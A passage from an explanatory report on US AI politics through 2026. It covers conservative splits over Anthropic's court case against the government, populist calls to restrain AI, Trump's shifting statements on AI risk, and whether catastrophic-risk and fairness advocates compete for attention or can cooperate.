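Conservatives and libertarians split over the case. The libertarian Cato Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology group on the right, joined briefs supporting Anthropic. So did Dean Ball, who had helped write the AI Action Plan in the White House. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a pro-Trump think tank, says it filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the government. Joel Thayer of AFPI argued that a company can't expect to work inside military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Republican presidents had appointed all three appeals judges, including Henderson.

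A deeper division is between the technology investors around Trump and populists who want AI restrained. Vance tried to hold the coalition together in March 2025 by telling technology investors that he belonged to both "tribes". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said that September that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". The same month, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing program before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. In October, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

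The populists complain about jobs, children, religion and the power of technology companies, but seldom about discrimination by algorithms. Several of their complaints lead naturally to safety rules, and Hawley's bill would be much stricter than Biden's order. The safety agenda therefore kept allies in the president's party, where the fairness agenda had very few.

### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

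On September 14, 2026, Trump posted repeatedly that fears of AI destroying humanity were a hoax. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote, and he compared the fears to warnings about climate change (RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026)). He called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and said that he was a sufficient guardrail (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026)). He also said that the country must not lose the race to China, and attacked Amodei for wanting to slow AI development (Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026)). He asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026)).

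Two weeks later he asked those same companies to police themselves, and in October he announced the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

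His tone changed more than his policy. He never called for compulsory rules, and he kept bringing up China. His posts also didn't reliably reflect what his officials did. They had restricted two of Anthropic's models over security fears in June, three months before he called the fears a hoax. The softer tone didn't extend to discrimination, and the EEOC withdrew another piece of guidance on it that October.

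### Did dismissing catastrophe make room for present harms?

The distraction argument claims that talk of catastrophe crowds out work on present harms. If that were true, there should have been more room for this work after federal officials dismissed such talk in 2025. Some present harms did gain federal attention, but others lost it.

| Present harm | Federal action from January 2025 |
|---|---|
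| Sexual images shared without consent, including deepfakes | Gained: TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 |
| Chatbots that may harm children | Gained: FTC inquiry into seven companies, September 2025 |
| Discrimination in hiring, credit and housing | Lost: agencies closed cases and withdrew rules |
| Misinformation | Lost: National Science Foundation canceled research grants; White House told NIST to drop the subject |

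The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Websites had until May 2026 to prepare for the 48-hour deletion rule, which the FTC enforces. The House passed the act 409 to 2, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. Digital rights groups objected that the short deadline would lead websites to also delete lawful images.

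The Take It Down Act is poor evidence that dismissing catastrophic risk made room for concern about other AI harms. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2024, and the Senate passed a first version that December, two months before Vance spoke in Paris. The act protected sympathetic victims and didn't depend on any contested theory of discrimination. Concern about nonconsensual sexual images also had limits. In January 2026 Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would adopt Musk's chatbot Grok, which Defense One described as known for its willingness to create sexually explicit images of children.

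Discrimination is the more important case because many who made the distraction argument cared most about it. Federal work on discrimination shrank sharply just after officials dismissed catastrophic risk. That counts against a simple version of the argument, in which attention taken away from catastrophic risk automatically shifts to discrimination.

But one administration's choices can't settle whether attention to catastrophic AI risk comes at the expense of attention to bias. Trump's officials opposed the main legal tool against algorithmic discrimination for reasons of their own, so they wouldn't have redirected attention from safety to bias. The argument was also about newspapers, universities and charitable foundations, where talk of catastrophe never stopped. Biden's record doesn't settle the question either, because although he pursued both agendas at once, he might have done more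 about discrimination if he had ignored frontier models.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read headlines about AI catastrophe. Those headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that one fear doesn't simply replace the other in people's minds, but weaker evidence about agencies and foundations, which have fixed budgets and have to choose what to fund.

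### Allies or competitors

Well before 2025, some writers had urged the two camps to cooperate. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, warned that the quarrel could leave both kinds of risk unmanaged. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. The coalition against the moratorium on state laws worked in much this way, as did the support for Anthropic in Washington. In their *Unopposed Motion* (2026), the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT sided with a company known for warning about catastrophe. Anthropic's restriction on surveillance made that fairly easy, since it protected something these groups already cared about.

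Others think the conflict is real. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands would concentrate power and leave society less resilient. On this view, some safety policies make present harms worse. *The TESCREAL bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) traces both the fear of AI catastrophe and the enthusiasm for building advanced AI to the same group of ideologies, which gives critics of those ideologies little reason to ally with either side. Some safety advocates also want to keep the two agendas separate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction for two decades, uses the joking term "notkilleveryoneism" because he thinks "AI safety" has come to cover too many lesser problems.

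Politics under Trump has given safety advocates another reason to avoid allying with civil rights groups. They can get a hearing by talking about national security, and an alliance might lose them Republican votes. Safety policy focused on national security also hinders fairness work. An auditor looking for discrimination needs access to a model and permission to publish the results, but the 2026 framework limits who can use a model under review, and the government has stopped publishing its evaluations. Both camps could support a law that let outsiders test models and publish most of what they found. Safety advocates would want exceptions for findings that could help someone build a weapon, and the two camps would still have to agree on how to divide the testers' time.
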